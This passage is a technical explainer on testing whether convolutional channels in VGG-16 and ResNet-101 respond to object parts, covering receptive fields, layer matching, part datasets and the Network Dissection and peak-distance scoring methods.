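# Testing whether convolutional channels correspond to object parts, with VGG-16 and ResNet-101 compared

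## The question, the channels and the two networks

A convolutional neural network is a computer program for recognising images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the stack of number grids it receives into a new stack. The designers choose the number and size of the layers, and training on labelled photographs sets the weights, the numbers with which the layers compute. For an image classifier, the labels name whole objects, such as "car" or "horse", and do not mark parts such as wheels or legs. Even so, some grids in the later layers have their highest values where a photograph shows a wheel, a leg or a head.

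Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, define semantic parts as object regions that humans can interpret. The question is how to test whether a single channel responds to a single semantic part, and whether VGG-16 (2014) has more such channels than ResNet-101 (2015), which has a different architecture. Most of the measurements date from 2014 to 2021, and each holds for one network trained in one way.

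### From image to channel map

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window over all its input grids at once. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by its weights and adds the products to get one output number.

The online textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has an example small enough to check by hand. The input consists of two 3×3 grids, which hold the numbers 0 to 8 and 1 to 9 in reading order. The window is 2×2, with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 for the first grid and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the second. With the window in the top left corner, the sum is

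(0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3) + (1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4) = 19 + 37 = 56.

One step to the right, the same weights give 72, and the two positions in the row below give 104 and 120. These four numbers form a 2×2 grid called the channel map. A layer outputs many channels side by side, each with its own weights. A second channel with every weight larger by one would turn the same input into 76, 100, 148 and 172. (Papers also call a channel a "filter" or a "unit", and a channel map a "feature map".) After the sum, most networks apply a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest unchanged.

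A channel uses the same weights at every position, so a pattern that produces a high value in one part of the image does so wherever it appears. The channel map can therefore be read as a rough map of where that pattern occurs, which is why most part tests test channels.

Each output cell in the example depends on a 2×2 patch of the input. This patch is the cell's receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence its activation. Receptive fields grow with depth. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that two 3×3 layers in a row have a 5×5 receptive field and three have a 7×7 one. In late layers, the receptive field can cover most of an object, but Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with any real influence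 fill only a fraction of it.

Stride is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells of a channel map. In the example it is 1. Networks increase the stride in later layers, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of cells. Pooling over 2×2 groups halves the width and height of a map and doubles the stride. At stride 16, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so a part smaller than that may fall within a single cell.

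### VGG-16 and ResNet-101

Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, each with a 3×3 window and a rectifier. They form five blocks of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 layers, and each block ends with 2×2 max pooling. Three fully connected layers follow. Their outputs have no spatial grid, and the last layer produces one score for each class. The standard version was trained on the 1.3 million training photographs from the 2012 ImageNet contest, which fall into 1,000 classes.

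Each layer of VGG-16 receives only the channel maps of the previous layer, so any information lost in one layer is unavailable to later layers.

ResNet-101 works by addition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the residual block, a group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's own input:

y = F(x) + x.

Here x is the stack of channel maps that enters the block, F(x) is what the layers inside compute from it, and y is the output. x and F(x) are added channel by channel and cell by cell, and a rectifier follows. If a cell holds 5 on entry and the layers inside compute −2 for it, the cell holds 3 on exit. If they compute 0, the 5 passes through unchanged.

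After an initial convolution and a pooling step, ResNet-101 has 33 residual blocks of three convolutional layers each, arranged in four stages of 3, 4, 23 and 3 blocks. In the third stage, for example, a 1×1 layer reduces 1,024 channels to 256, a 3×3 layer processes those 256, and another 1×1 layer restores 1,024 so that the result can be added to the block's input. The number of output channels changes only in the first block of a stage, where a 1×1 convolution on the shortcut makes the sizes match. Within a stage, a channel therefore keeps its position from block to block, and each block adds to the channel's map and then sets negative values to zero. "A channel of ResNet-101" can mean either a channel inside a block or one at its output, and a measurement on one may not hold for the other.

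For a 224×224 image the two networks line up as follows.

| Stride | Map size | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 (channels at block output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | block 1: 2 layers, 64 channels | none |
| 2 | 112×112 | block 2: 2 layers, 128 channels | first convolution, 64 channels |
| 4 | 56×56 | block 3: 3 layers, 256 channels | stage 1: 3 residual blocks, 256 channels |
| 8 | 28×28 | block 4: 3 layers, 512 channels | stage 2: 4 residual blocks, 512 channels |
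| 16 | 14×14 | block 5: 3 layers, 512 channels | stage 3: 23 residual blocks, 1,024 channels |
| 32 | 7×7 | final pooling only | stage 4: 3 residual blocks, 2,048 channels |

VGG-16's fifth block ("conv5") and ResNet-101's fourth stage ("conv5_x") are easy to mistake for equivalents because of their names, but their strides differ by a factor of two. When He and colleagues used both networks in the same object detector, they treated ResNet-101's 91 convolutional layers through the end of its third stage as the counterpart of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers.

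The two networks also differ in several ways besides the shortcuts. ResNet-101 is much deeper and has more channels in its last layers. It rescales the activations after each convolution (batch normalisation), which the original VGG-16 does not do. It is also the better classifier. In He and colleagues' tests on the ImageNet validation images, its top prediction was wrong 21.75% of the time, against 28.07% for VGG-16. If one network turns out to have more part-like channels, the shortcuts' addition is only one of several possible causes.

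### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a network "learns parts" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Some channel responds to a given part. To test this for wheels, one searches all the channels for one whose map is high on wheels and low elsewhere.
2. Most channels respond to some part. This calls for a count over every channel in a layer, including the ones nobody can put a name to.
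3. A channel responds to its part and to nothing else. Here one has to look at everything that produces high values in the channel, above all in images where the part is absent.
4. The network uses the channel to classify. Observation alone cannot establish this. One has to interfere, for instance by setting the channel's activations to zero (ablation), and see whether the class scores change.

None of these claims implies the next. If one channel in a layer of 512 detects wheels well, the first claim holds for wheels, even if the other 511 respond to nothing recognisable. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a channel that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It would pass a test that used only car images, but it fails the third claim. They suggest that all three may share some higher-order pattern that people are unaware of. A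 channel can also respond reliably to wheels but be barely used by the network, because the later layers give it almost no weight.

It is also unclear what should count as a part. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, note that the mouth, eyes and nose are functional parts of a face that happen to have names, and that the parts useful for recognition may be different. A channel that responds to the lower edge of a wheel together with a strip of road might be very useful to a classifier and still fail any test based on named parts. A low count of part-like channels therefore does not mean that the remaining channels contribute nothing to recognition.

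### What researchers saw in the strongest images

The idea that channels correspond to object parts came from visualizing what activates them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, similar in design to AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They collected the nine strongest activations over the validation images for a random selection of channels in each layer. To trace each activation back to the pixels that produced it, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, using a record of where each pooling step had found its maximum. The second layer showed corners and edges, and the third showed textures such as mesh. In the fourth, they found a channel for dog faces and another for birds' legs. The fifth showed whole objects, including keyboards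 and dogs, in varied poses.

They also masked the same facial feature in five frontal photographs of dogs and recorded which activations in the fifth layer rose and which fell. If the layer encodes "left eye" consistently, covering that eye should have similar effects in all five dogs. The disagreement between dogs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random patches. This is decent evidence, though from only five images, that the layer as a whole responds similarly to the same part in different dogs. Because the test compares entire layers, it cannot show whether any one channel is responsible.

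In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images that maximised a class's score. For real photographs, they computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would move the class score most. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cite this work and Zeiler and Fergus's as sources of the belief that parts emerge. But it visualised the class scores in the last layer and didn't examine intermediate channels, so it provides evidence about which regions matter to the output but doesn't test the first three claims.

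Zhou and colleagues had outside judges interpret the channels of two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each channel, they saw the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly. They named the common theme, struck out the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six types, including "object part". Around 60% of the channels in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. The workers labelled one channel in the scene network's last convolutional layer "legs", and 96% of its images fitted that label. The scene network had more channels for whole objects and fewer for parts than the ImageNet network, so what a network learns to classify appears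 to affect what its channels respond to.

### Why a few images could not settle it

An image patch usually contains more than one thing. The book chapter *Learned Features* describes a channel whose most strongly activating images all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer channel whose most strongly activating patches seemed to have nothing in common until they traced the activations back to the input pixels, which highlighted the grass in the background.

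A strong response also does not show what the classifier relies on. When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. The lettering channel may still have contributed to the classification.

The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjective reading of such pictures a major limitation, since the people who inspect them are typically the people who developed the method. Zhou and colleagues' use of paid workers partly addresses this objection.

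They do not help with the biggest problem, which is that the top images show only a channel's strongest responses. Suppose a collection contains 3,000 wheels and a channel responds strongly to 60 of them. If its top 60 images all show wheels, a judge would call it a perfect wheel channel, even though it missed 98% of the wheels. The top images also leave out moderate responses, where a channel may react to headlights, plates and clock faces as often as to wheels. The difference is large in practice. In a version of AlexNet adapted for object detection, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted 59 of 105 annotated parts as present when people judged each channel's ten strongest images per object class, but only 34 when the team scored detections against every labelled instance of a part.

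## Choosing layers and part annotations

Scoring a channel against every labelled instance of a part requires first choosing which layer to read in each network and which labelled photographs to use. A layer with a coarse grid lowers the scores for small parts regardless of what its channels respond to, and a label set without door handles makes a channel that detects door handles perfectly look meaningless.

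### The candidate layers

In VGG-16 the usual choice is conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-101 the two candidates are the outputs of the last blocks in the third and fourth stages, which He and colleagues call conv4 and conv5.

| Layer, for a 224×224 image | Grid | Stride | Channels | Convolutional layers so far | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 14×14 | 16 | 512 | 13 of 13 | 196 |
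| ResNet-101, end of conv4 | 14×14 | 16 | 1,024 | 91 of 100 | 811 or 835 |
| ResNet-101, end of conv5 | 7×7 | 32 | 2,048 | 100 of 100 | 971 or 1,027 |

In ResNet-101, the end of conv4 has the same grid as VGG-16's conv5_3, while the end of conv5 matches conv5_3's position in the network, just before the classifier. Neither has the same number of channels as conv5_3. This affects any test that picks the best channel for a part, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance among the 2,048 channels at the end of conv5 than among the 512 in conv5_3.

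### Receptive fields step by step

A cell of the input image has a receptive field of one pixel. Each layer then adds its kernel size (the width of its window) minus 1, multiplied by the stride of the grid it reads. A layer's own stride counts only from the next layer on. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write this as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁),

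where kₗ is the kernel size of layer l and the s values are the strides of the layers before it. For VGG-16 the sum runs as follows.

| Layers | Stride of the grid they read | Each layer adds | Receptive field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| block 1: two 3×3 layers | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2×2 pooling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| block 2: two 3×3 layers | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 2×2 pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| block 3: three 3×3 layers | 4 | 8 | 40 |
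| 2×2 pooling | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| block 4: three 3×3 layers | 8 | 16 | 92 |
| 2×2 pooling | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| block 5: three 3×3 layers | 16 | 32 | 196 |

The final pooling adds another 16 pixels, which brings the total to 212, the figure that Araujo, Norris and Sim list for VGG-16.

ResNet-101 starts with a 7×7 convolution at stride 2 and a 3×3 pooling step at stride 2, which bring the receptive field to 7 and then 7 + 2×2 = 11 pixels. In each residual block, only the 3×3 layer enlarges the field, because 1×1 layers add nothing. Shortcuts don't enlarge it either, because a cell's receptive field is the largest one among the paths leading to it. The three blocks of the first stage work on a grid with a stride of 4 pixels, so each adds 2×4 = 8 pixels, for a total of 35.

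From here on, the answer depends on which of two versions of the network is used. The first block of each later stage halves the grid by using a stride of 2 in one of its layers. In the original design this is the first 1×1 layer, so the 3×3 layer operates on the coarser grid. The second stage then adds 4×16 = 64 pixels and the third adds 23×32 = 736, for a total of 835. According to the documentation page for PyTorch's *ResNet*, its version moves the stride to the 3×3 layer, a variant known as ResNet V1.5 that is slightly more accurate. In that version, the 3×3 layer of the first block still operates on the finer grid and adds half as much as in the original design. The second stage therefore adds 8 + 3×16 = 56 pixels and the third adds 16 + 22×32 = 720, for a total of 811.

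The fourth stage brings the totals to 1,027 and 971. Araujo, Norris and Sim list 1,027 for ResNet-101, and *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) lists 971. The 24-pixel difference between 811 and 835 hardly matters for a part test, since both fields are far larger than the image. But the two versions also have different weights, so any result for "ResNet-101" should be reported with the version used.

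The position of a receptive field matters as well as its size. In VGG-16, the receptive field of the first cell of conv5_3 is centred on the middle of the top left 16×16 square of the photograph. Araujo, Norris and Sim show that when every window is odd in width and every layer pads its input by half a window, the centres lie at pixels 0, S, 2S and so on, where S is the stride. ResNets normally have this padding, so each field in conv4 is centred on the top left corner of its square, 7.5 pixels above and to the left of the middle. In conv5 the offset is 15.5 pixels, more than the width of a small eye. Simply stretching a ResNet's map over the photograph therefore moves every response down and to the right by these amounts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) avoids the error by anchoring the enlarged map at the centres of the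 receptive fields.

### Why the effective field is smaller

Luo and colleagues measured the influence of each pixel in a receptive field by taking the derivative of one output cell with respect to that pixel. Central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the output.

Central pixels in the field have more paths to the output cell than pixels at the edge. In one dimension, three layers with a three-cell window give a field seven pixels wide, with 27 paths to the output cell. The number of paths from each pixel, in order, is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one. With more layers, this profile approaches a Gaussian. If all weights are equal and the window is three cells wide, the full field after n layers is 2n + 1 pixels wide and the standard deviation is √(2n/3). Going from 6 layers to 24 widens the full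 field from 13 to 49 pixels but only doubles the standard deviation, from 2 to 4.

Luo and colleagues also found that skip connections, such as ResNet's shortcuts, make the effective field smaller and that training makes it larger. When they trained a ResNet with 16 residual blocks to label street scenes, the diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150, compared with a theoretical field of 505 pixels.

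*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* fitted a Gaussian to ResNet-101's effective receptive field and found a standard deviation of about 60 pixels, compared with a theoretical field 971 pixels wide. The standard deviation was also about 60 pixels for ResNet-152, which has a theoretical field of 1,451, so the extra 480 pixels seem to make little difference. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) used images 1,024 pixels wide and found that 20% of the pixel contributions to ResNet-101 came from a central area of 103×103 pixels. More than 99% came from within 23.4% of the image, a square about 495 pixels wide.

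The gap between ResNet-101 and VGG-16 is smaller by these measurements, but a ResNet cell still isn't local. Two standard deviations on either side of the centre spans 240 pixels, which is wider than a whole 224-pixel image. A high value in the cell over a wheel may therefore depend partly on the door, the road or the other wheel.

### Small parts on coarse grids

Suppose a cat's eye covers 12×12 pixels of the network's input image, and the smallest area a channel map can mark is one cell. If the eye lies within a single cell, it fills 144/256 = 56% of the cell at stride 16 and 144/1,024 = 14% at stride 32. These are also the highest possible values for intersection over union, because even a channel that responds only to eyes marks the whole cell.

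At stride 16, a 12-pixel eye in a random position fits inside one cell only about one time in ten. In the worst case it sits where four cells meet, and marking all four gives an IoU of 14%. At stride 32, the same position gives 3.5%. The worst position on VGG-16's grid therefore gives the same IoU as the best position on ResNet-101's conv5 grid, even before any difference between the channels themselves. For comparison, Zhou, Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector when its IoU exceeds 4%.

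Smoothing the map as it is enlarged reduces these limits. The marked area can then be smaller than a cell, and the peak shifts towards the eye if neighbouring cells respond in proportion to how much of the eye they contain. An isolated peak, however, always ends up in the same spot within its cell.

Small parts do score worse. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues adapted AlexNet for object detection and found a correlation of 0.7 between a part's average size relative to its object and the average precision of the best group of channels for that part. Average precision was 72.3 for horse torsos and 6.6 for horse ears. The grid can't be the whole explanation, because bicycle wheels and human heads take up only around 20% of the object and still reached about 60. The team attributes this to how useful those parts are for recognising the object. The ears may score badly partly because they contribute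 little to recognising horses.

Enlarging the photograph to 448×448 pixels instead gives conv5 of ResNet-101 a 14×14 grid. The eye is then 24 pixels wide and the ceiling returns to 56%, but the network also receives objects at twice the scale. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 84.64% at the original size, 92.79% with the images enlarged to 224 pixels and 86.77% at 1,024. The largest images also shifted most of the useful processing to later layers. Each of these networks was tested at the size it was trained on, so enlarging the input of an already trained network probably disturbs it more. A score from a 448-pixel input is a useful check on the effect of the grid, but it should be reported in a separate column.

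### Where to read a residual block

In VGG-16 there is little doubt about what "the channel map of conv5_3" means: the result of a convolution after the rectifier. A residual block of ResNet-101 has several places where one could take a map. The order of operations in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* fixes what each contains. In conv4 the main options are these:

- After the 3×3 layer and its rectifier, inside the branch. There are 256 channels here, none with negative values, and the block has computed all of them afresh.
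- After the last 1×1 layer and its normalisation, before the addition. There are 1,024 channels, and their values can be negative. This is the block's own contribution.
- After the addition and the rectifier. There are again 1,024 channels, now without negative values, and they are what the next block receives.

Each of the two rectified maps resembles conv5_3 in one respect. The map inside the branch comes from a single 3×3 convolution and a rectifier, as conv5_3 does, but it reaches the rest of the network only through one more layer of the same block. Later layers depend only on the block output, as they do on conv5_3 in VGG-16, but part of that output comes from earlier blocks, so a match between one of its channels and a part does not show that the last block produced the response.

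The residual addition also makes the receptive field harder to interpret because, as Richter and colleagues point out, the resulting map holds information from several receptive-field sizes at once. At the end of conv4, the shortest path from the photograph runs through the first convolution, the pooling step and then only shortcuts, and has a receptive field 11 pixels wide. The longest path has the 811- or 835-pixel field listed in the table.

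The block output after the rectifier is the sensible default for comparing ResNet-101 with VGG-16, with the 3×3 map as a second measurement. "The last convolutional layer" is a poor description for a ResNet, because software that looks for the last convolution by name returns the map before the shortcut is added.

### Matching by stride, depth or receptive field

Matching the layers by stride means comparing conv5_3 in VGG-16 with the end of conv4 in ResNet-101. Both produce a 14×14 grid, which removes the handicap for small parts. However, ResNet-101 has nine more convolutional layers after conv4, and part-like channels might appear or disappear in them.

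In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) chose layers that fit this rule. To train channels to respond to consistent parts or regions, they modified the top convolutional layer of VGG-16 but the last layer of conv4 in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used the feature maps after the rectifier. Their stated reason for choosing these layers was that high layers are more likely to represent parts, not that the strides agree. For DenseNet, they used the top layer.

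Matching layers by relative depth gives the other pairing. Zhou, Bau and colleagues compare networks at the last convolutional layer, reasoning that most channels for objects and other semantic concepts emerge there. At that layer, VGG-16 has a stride of 16 and 512 channels, while ResNet-152 has a stride of 32 and 2,048 channels. This is a fair way to compare what each network has available just before it classifies, but a bad way to compare how they represent eyes and ears, because the grid gets coarser as the architecture changes and the two effects can't be separated.

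Matching layers by theoretical receptive field does not work, because it would pair VGG-16's last convolutional layer with a ResNet-101 layer about a third of the way through the network. In the original ResNet-101, the field is 99 pixels at the start of conv4 and grows by 32 with each block, so it reaches 195 after the third block. In PyTorch's version, it reaches 203 after the fourth.

The layers beyond that point can still contribute to accuracy. Richter and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of several networks to see where accuracy stopped rising. In VGG networks on 32-pixel images, accuracy stopped rising near the first layer whose input already had a receptive field larger than the image. In ResNet-18, it kept rising well after that layer, but when they removed the shortcut connections, it stopped early again.

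The effective field would be a better criterion, but it has to be measured in both networks at the chosen layers, and it is an average over many images and channels. It is more practical to use the end of conv4 for the main comparison and report conv5 separately. If ResNet-101 does worse than VGG-16 on small parts only in conv5, the grid is the most likely cause. A deficit that also appears in conv4, and for torsos as well as eyes, needs another explanation.

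### What the part data sets label

PASCAL-Part (2014) adds pixel-level outlines of parts to the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2010, an older object-detection dataset. Its labels are detailed enough to separate a car's front left wheel from its back left one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged the wheel labels into "car wheel" and joined upper and lower arms into one part. They dropped parts with ten examples or fewer, such as the bicycle headlight, which had one, and parts whose width and height averaged 15 pixels or less, such as eyebrows. This left 105 parts across 16 object classes. Some parts, such as car door handles, have no label in PASCAL-Part.

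Zhou, Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, which combines PASCAL-Part with ADE, a set of densely labelled scenes. Its 234 part labels have an average of 854 sample images each, and every label in the collection has at least ten. Broden also labels whole objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes, so a test can show that a channel matches "black" better than "wheel".

Broden and PASCAL-Part treat animal parts differently. Broden merges labels by word and ignores position, so a cat's left front leg is labeled both "cat" and "leg", and the legs of horses and cows are also labeled "leg". The PASCAL-Part tests treat horse legs as a separate part. A channel that responds only to horse legs can therefore do well in those tests but poorly in Broden, where it misses every other leg. A channel that responds to legs in general has the advantage in Broden.

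CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, each marked with up to fifteen body points, such as the beak, crown and wings. Points suit parts that are too small to outline, but they have no area, so IoU does not apply. A test has to measure how close a channel's peak is to the point instead. Because the dataset contains only birds, the test also can't show whether a "beak" channel responds to teapot spouts.

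PartImageNet (2021) outlines parts in about 24,000 ImageNet photographs from 158 classes. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 were trained on the same kind of photographs, which removes one source of mismatch. The part labels are coarse, so a four-legged animal has a labelled head, body, feet and tail, but no labelled eyes or ears. The classifiers must also have trained on many of the photographs, because PartImageNet has about 150 per class and ImageNet's validation set has only 50. PartImageNet++ (2024) extends part annotation to all 1,000 classes, with 100 photographs for each.

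For comparing the two networks, PASCAL-Part is better for small parts of particular objects, and Broden is better for channels that might respond to something other than a part. PartImageNet is useful for checking whether a difference between the networks also appears outside the PASCAL photographs.

### Cropping to the object or keeping the background

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked for cow heads only inside the labelled boxes around cows. They expanded each box slightly to include some of the surroundings, then warped it to a fixed size before it entered the network. They also used photographs the network had trained on. They chose these conditions to favour the channels, because a part detector that does not emerge under them is unlikely to emerge under harder ones.

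Cropping changes the size of the parts. If a car spans 80 pixels of a 224-pixel image and its wheels are 12 pixels wide, enlarging the car to fill the frame makes the wheels about 34 pixels wide, which is wider than a conv5 cell. This removes much of ResNet-101's disadvantage on the coarse grid. However, warping a long car into a square makes its wheels tall and narrow.

Cropping also removes most false alarms from the background. Broden's photographs include the background, so a wheel channel's response to a dinner plate counts as an error in any image that has part labels. Cropped images are therefore the right test of whether some channel can find wheels on a car, while full images are the right test of whether it responds to little besides wheels. A comparison between VGG-16 and ResNet-101 can use either, provided that both networks receive the same pixels.

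## Scoring a channel map against part annotations

After choosing a layer and a set of labelled photographs, a tester needs a rule for scoring a channel map against a part label. One rule measures how well the region where the channel is active overlaps the outline of the part. Another measures the distance between the channel's peak and the position an annotator marked.

### The overlap test

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each channel as if it outlined one thing in a photograph, and compares the areas it outlines with the areas annotated for each of the 1,197 labels in Broden. The network processes the images without further training. The procedure for a channel k and a label c is as follows.

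1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect all the values of channel k, one for each cell of each map.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of these values exceed. Every channel gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cells with weighted averages of the nearest values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. For an image x, this gives the active region Mₖ(x).
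5. Compare the active region with L_c(x), the pixels that carry label c, and add up the results over the images:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The vertical bars mean the number of pixels in a region. The numerator adds up the pixels that are both active and labelled, and the denominator adds up the pixels that are active, labelled or both. Some of Broden's sources have no part labels, so the sums for a part include only images in which annotators labelled at least one part.

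Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector for label c if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a channel exceeds this threshold for several labels, they assign it the one with the highest IoU. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different labels assigned to its channels.

Suppose a wheel covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph, a channel's active region covers 2,500, and 700 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 2,500 − 700 = 2,800 pixels, so the IoU is 700/2,800 = 0.25. The channel passes a cut-off of 0.04 or 0.2 but fails one of 0.4. The active region covers 70% of the wheel, but 72% of the region lies outside the wheel.

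Because the formula adds up areas before dividing, activity in images without the part lowers the score. If the channel is also active over 2,500 pixels of a second photograph, which has labelled parts but no wheel, the union grows to 5,300 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.13. With six such photographs, the IoU falls to 0.039 and the channel no longer counts as a wheel detector. Adding up areas also gives large parts more weight, so one wheel of 10,000 pixels counts as much as ten wheels of 1,000 pixels each.

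### What the two thresholds do

The 0.5% threshold limits each channel to marking 0.5% of grid positions across all images. That averages about one cell per image on a 14×14 grid and one cell in every four images on a 7×7 grid. A channel that responds to something rare can mark many cells in each of a few images.

This fixed share also limits the score for small parts. If a part covers 0.1% of all pixels and the active region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.2, even when the channel's highest values all fall on the part. For a part that covers 0.01%, the limit is 0.02, which is below the cut-off. (The real limits are somewhat looser, because active pixels in images without part labels don't count.)

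Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried thresholds that kept from 0.25% to 4% of a channel's activations. They found fewer objects when they kept less than 0.5%. With larger shares, channels matched colours, textures and other general concepts. One channel responded to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was the colour brown. A claim that a channel "detects legs" therefore depends partly on how much of its activity the tester looked at.

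A cut-off of 0.04 is well above what unrelated regions would give, although it looks very lenient. If a channel's active pixels made up 0.5% of the total and fell at random with respect to a part covering 0.1%, the expected IoU would be about 0.0008. Even a label that covered every pixel would give only 0.005. The margin over a realistic chance level is smaller, because real channels and parts are never placed at random. Both may favour the middle of the photograph, for instance.

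Even good matches don't score very high. In VGG-16 trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million scene photographs, Bau and colleagues' best channel for dogs had an IoU of 0.205 and the best one for houses 0.070. The highest value among their examples from three architectures was 0.293, for trains, so a cut-off of 0.4 would have rejected all of them. They report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank, so counts from studies with different cut-offs are not comparable.

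### Whether people agreed with the labels

Bau and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the automatic labels. They used AlexNet trained on Places205, the 205-category scene collection, because workers in the 2015 study of scene networks had already described its channels in their own words. They kept only the channels whose descriptions other workers confirmed, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. Workers then saw the 15 images that activated a channel most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from the automatic procedure.

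In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, since Broden has few words for simple edges and colour patterns. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also list results by type of concept: for part channels in the last layer, workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 88% of the human ones. There were only 16 such channels, so the gap is about two channels.

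Some disagreements were about word choice. The procedure labelled one channel "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where they had written "windows". Broden did not contain the phrase "horizontal lines", so the procedure assigned the nearest label available.

### The peak test

In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) compared points. They searched a network with AlexNet's architecture, trained on the 2012 ImageNet photographs, for channels that could locate the labelled body points in CUB-200-2011, a data set the network had never been trained on.

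They read the last pooling layer, which has 256 channels with a 6×6 grid each. That is too coarse to locate a beak accurately, so they computed a gradient map for each channel. They added up the channel's 36 values and calculated how much a small change to each pixel of the photograph would alter the sum. The resulting map has the photograph's full resolution. It shows the pixels that influence the channel, which is slightly different from showing where the channel is active.

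The next step reduces the map to one point, the activation centre. The team fitted two Gaussian clusters to the pixel positions, giving more weight to pixels with larger absolute gradients, and took the middle of the more prominent cluster. A stray pixel affects this centre less than it affects the position of the maximum.

For each body part, they then chose the channel whose centres lay closest to the annotators' points over the N training images:

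k̂ = argminₖ Σᵢ ‖μᵢᵏ − zᵢ‖².

Here μᵢᵏ is the activation centre of channel k in image i, zᵢ is the labelled position, and argmin selects the channel with the smallest sum. Simon and colleagues describe this in words as the smallest mean distance, but the formula squares the distances, so large misses weigh more. For example, a channel that misses by 10 pixels in each of four images has a mean distance of 10 pixels and a sum of 400. A channel that is exactly right in three images and misses by 30 pixels in the fourth has a smaller mean distance, 7.5 pixels, but a larger sum, 900, so the formula selects the first channel.

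To locate the part in a new photograph, the method computes the chosen channel's gradient map and returns the map's activation centre. If the map is zero everywhere, the method treats the part as hidden.

On the test photographs, the average error was 0.16 of the diagonal of the box around the bird when the search stayed inside the box, and 0.17 when it covered the whole image. Taking the pixel with the largest gradient inside the box also gave 0.17. The comparison method, part transfer, which copies labelled positions from similar training photographs, had an error of 0.18. Selecting channels in the same way from a network trained only on the bird photographs gave an error of 0.36. The ability to locate bird parts therefore came from training on the much larger ImageNet dataset, even though it has no part labels.

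The choice of channels says more about the question of single parts than the average does.

| Chosen channel | Body parts | Mean error of the channel | Mean error of part transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | beak, breast, crown, forehead, nape, throat, left eye, right eye | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| 171 | belly, left leg, right leg | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| 73 | left wing, right wing | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
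| 6 | back | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 54 | tail | 0.33 | 0.28 |

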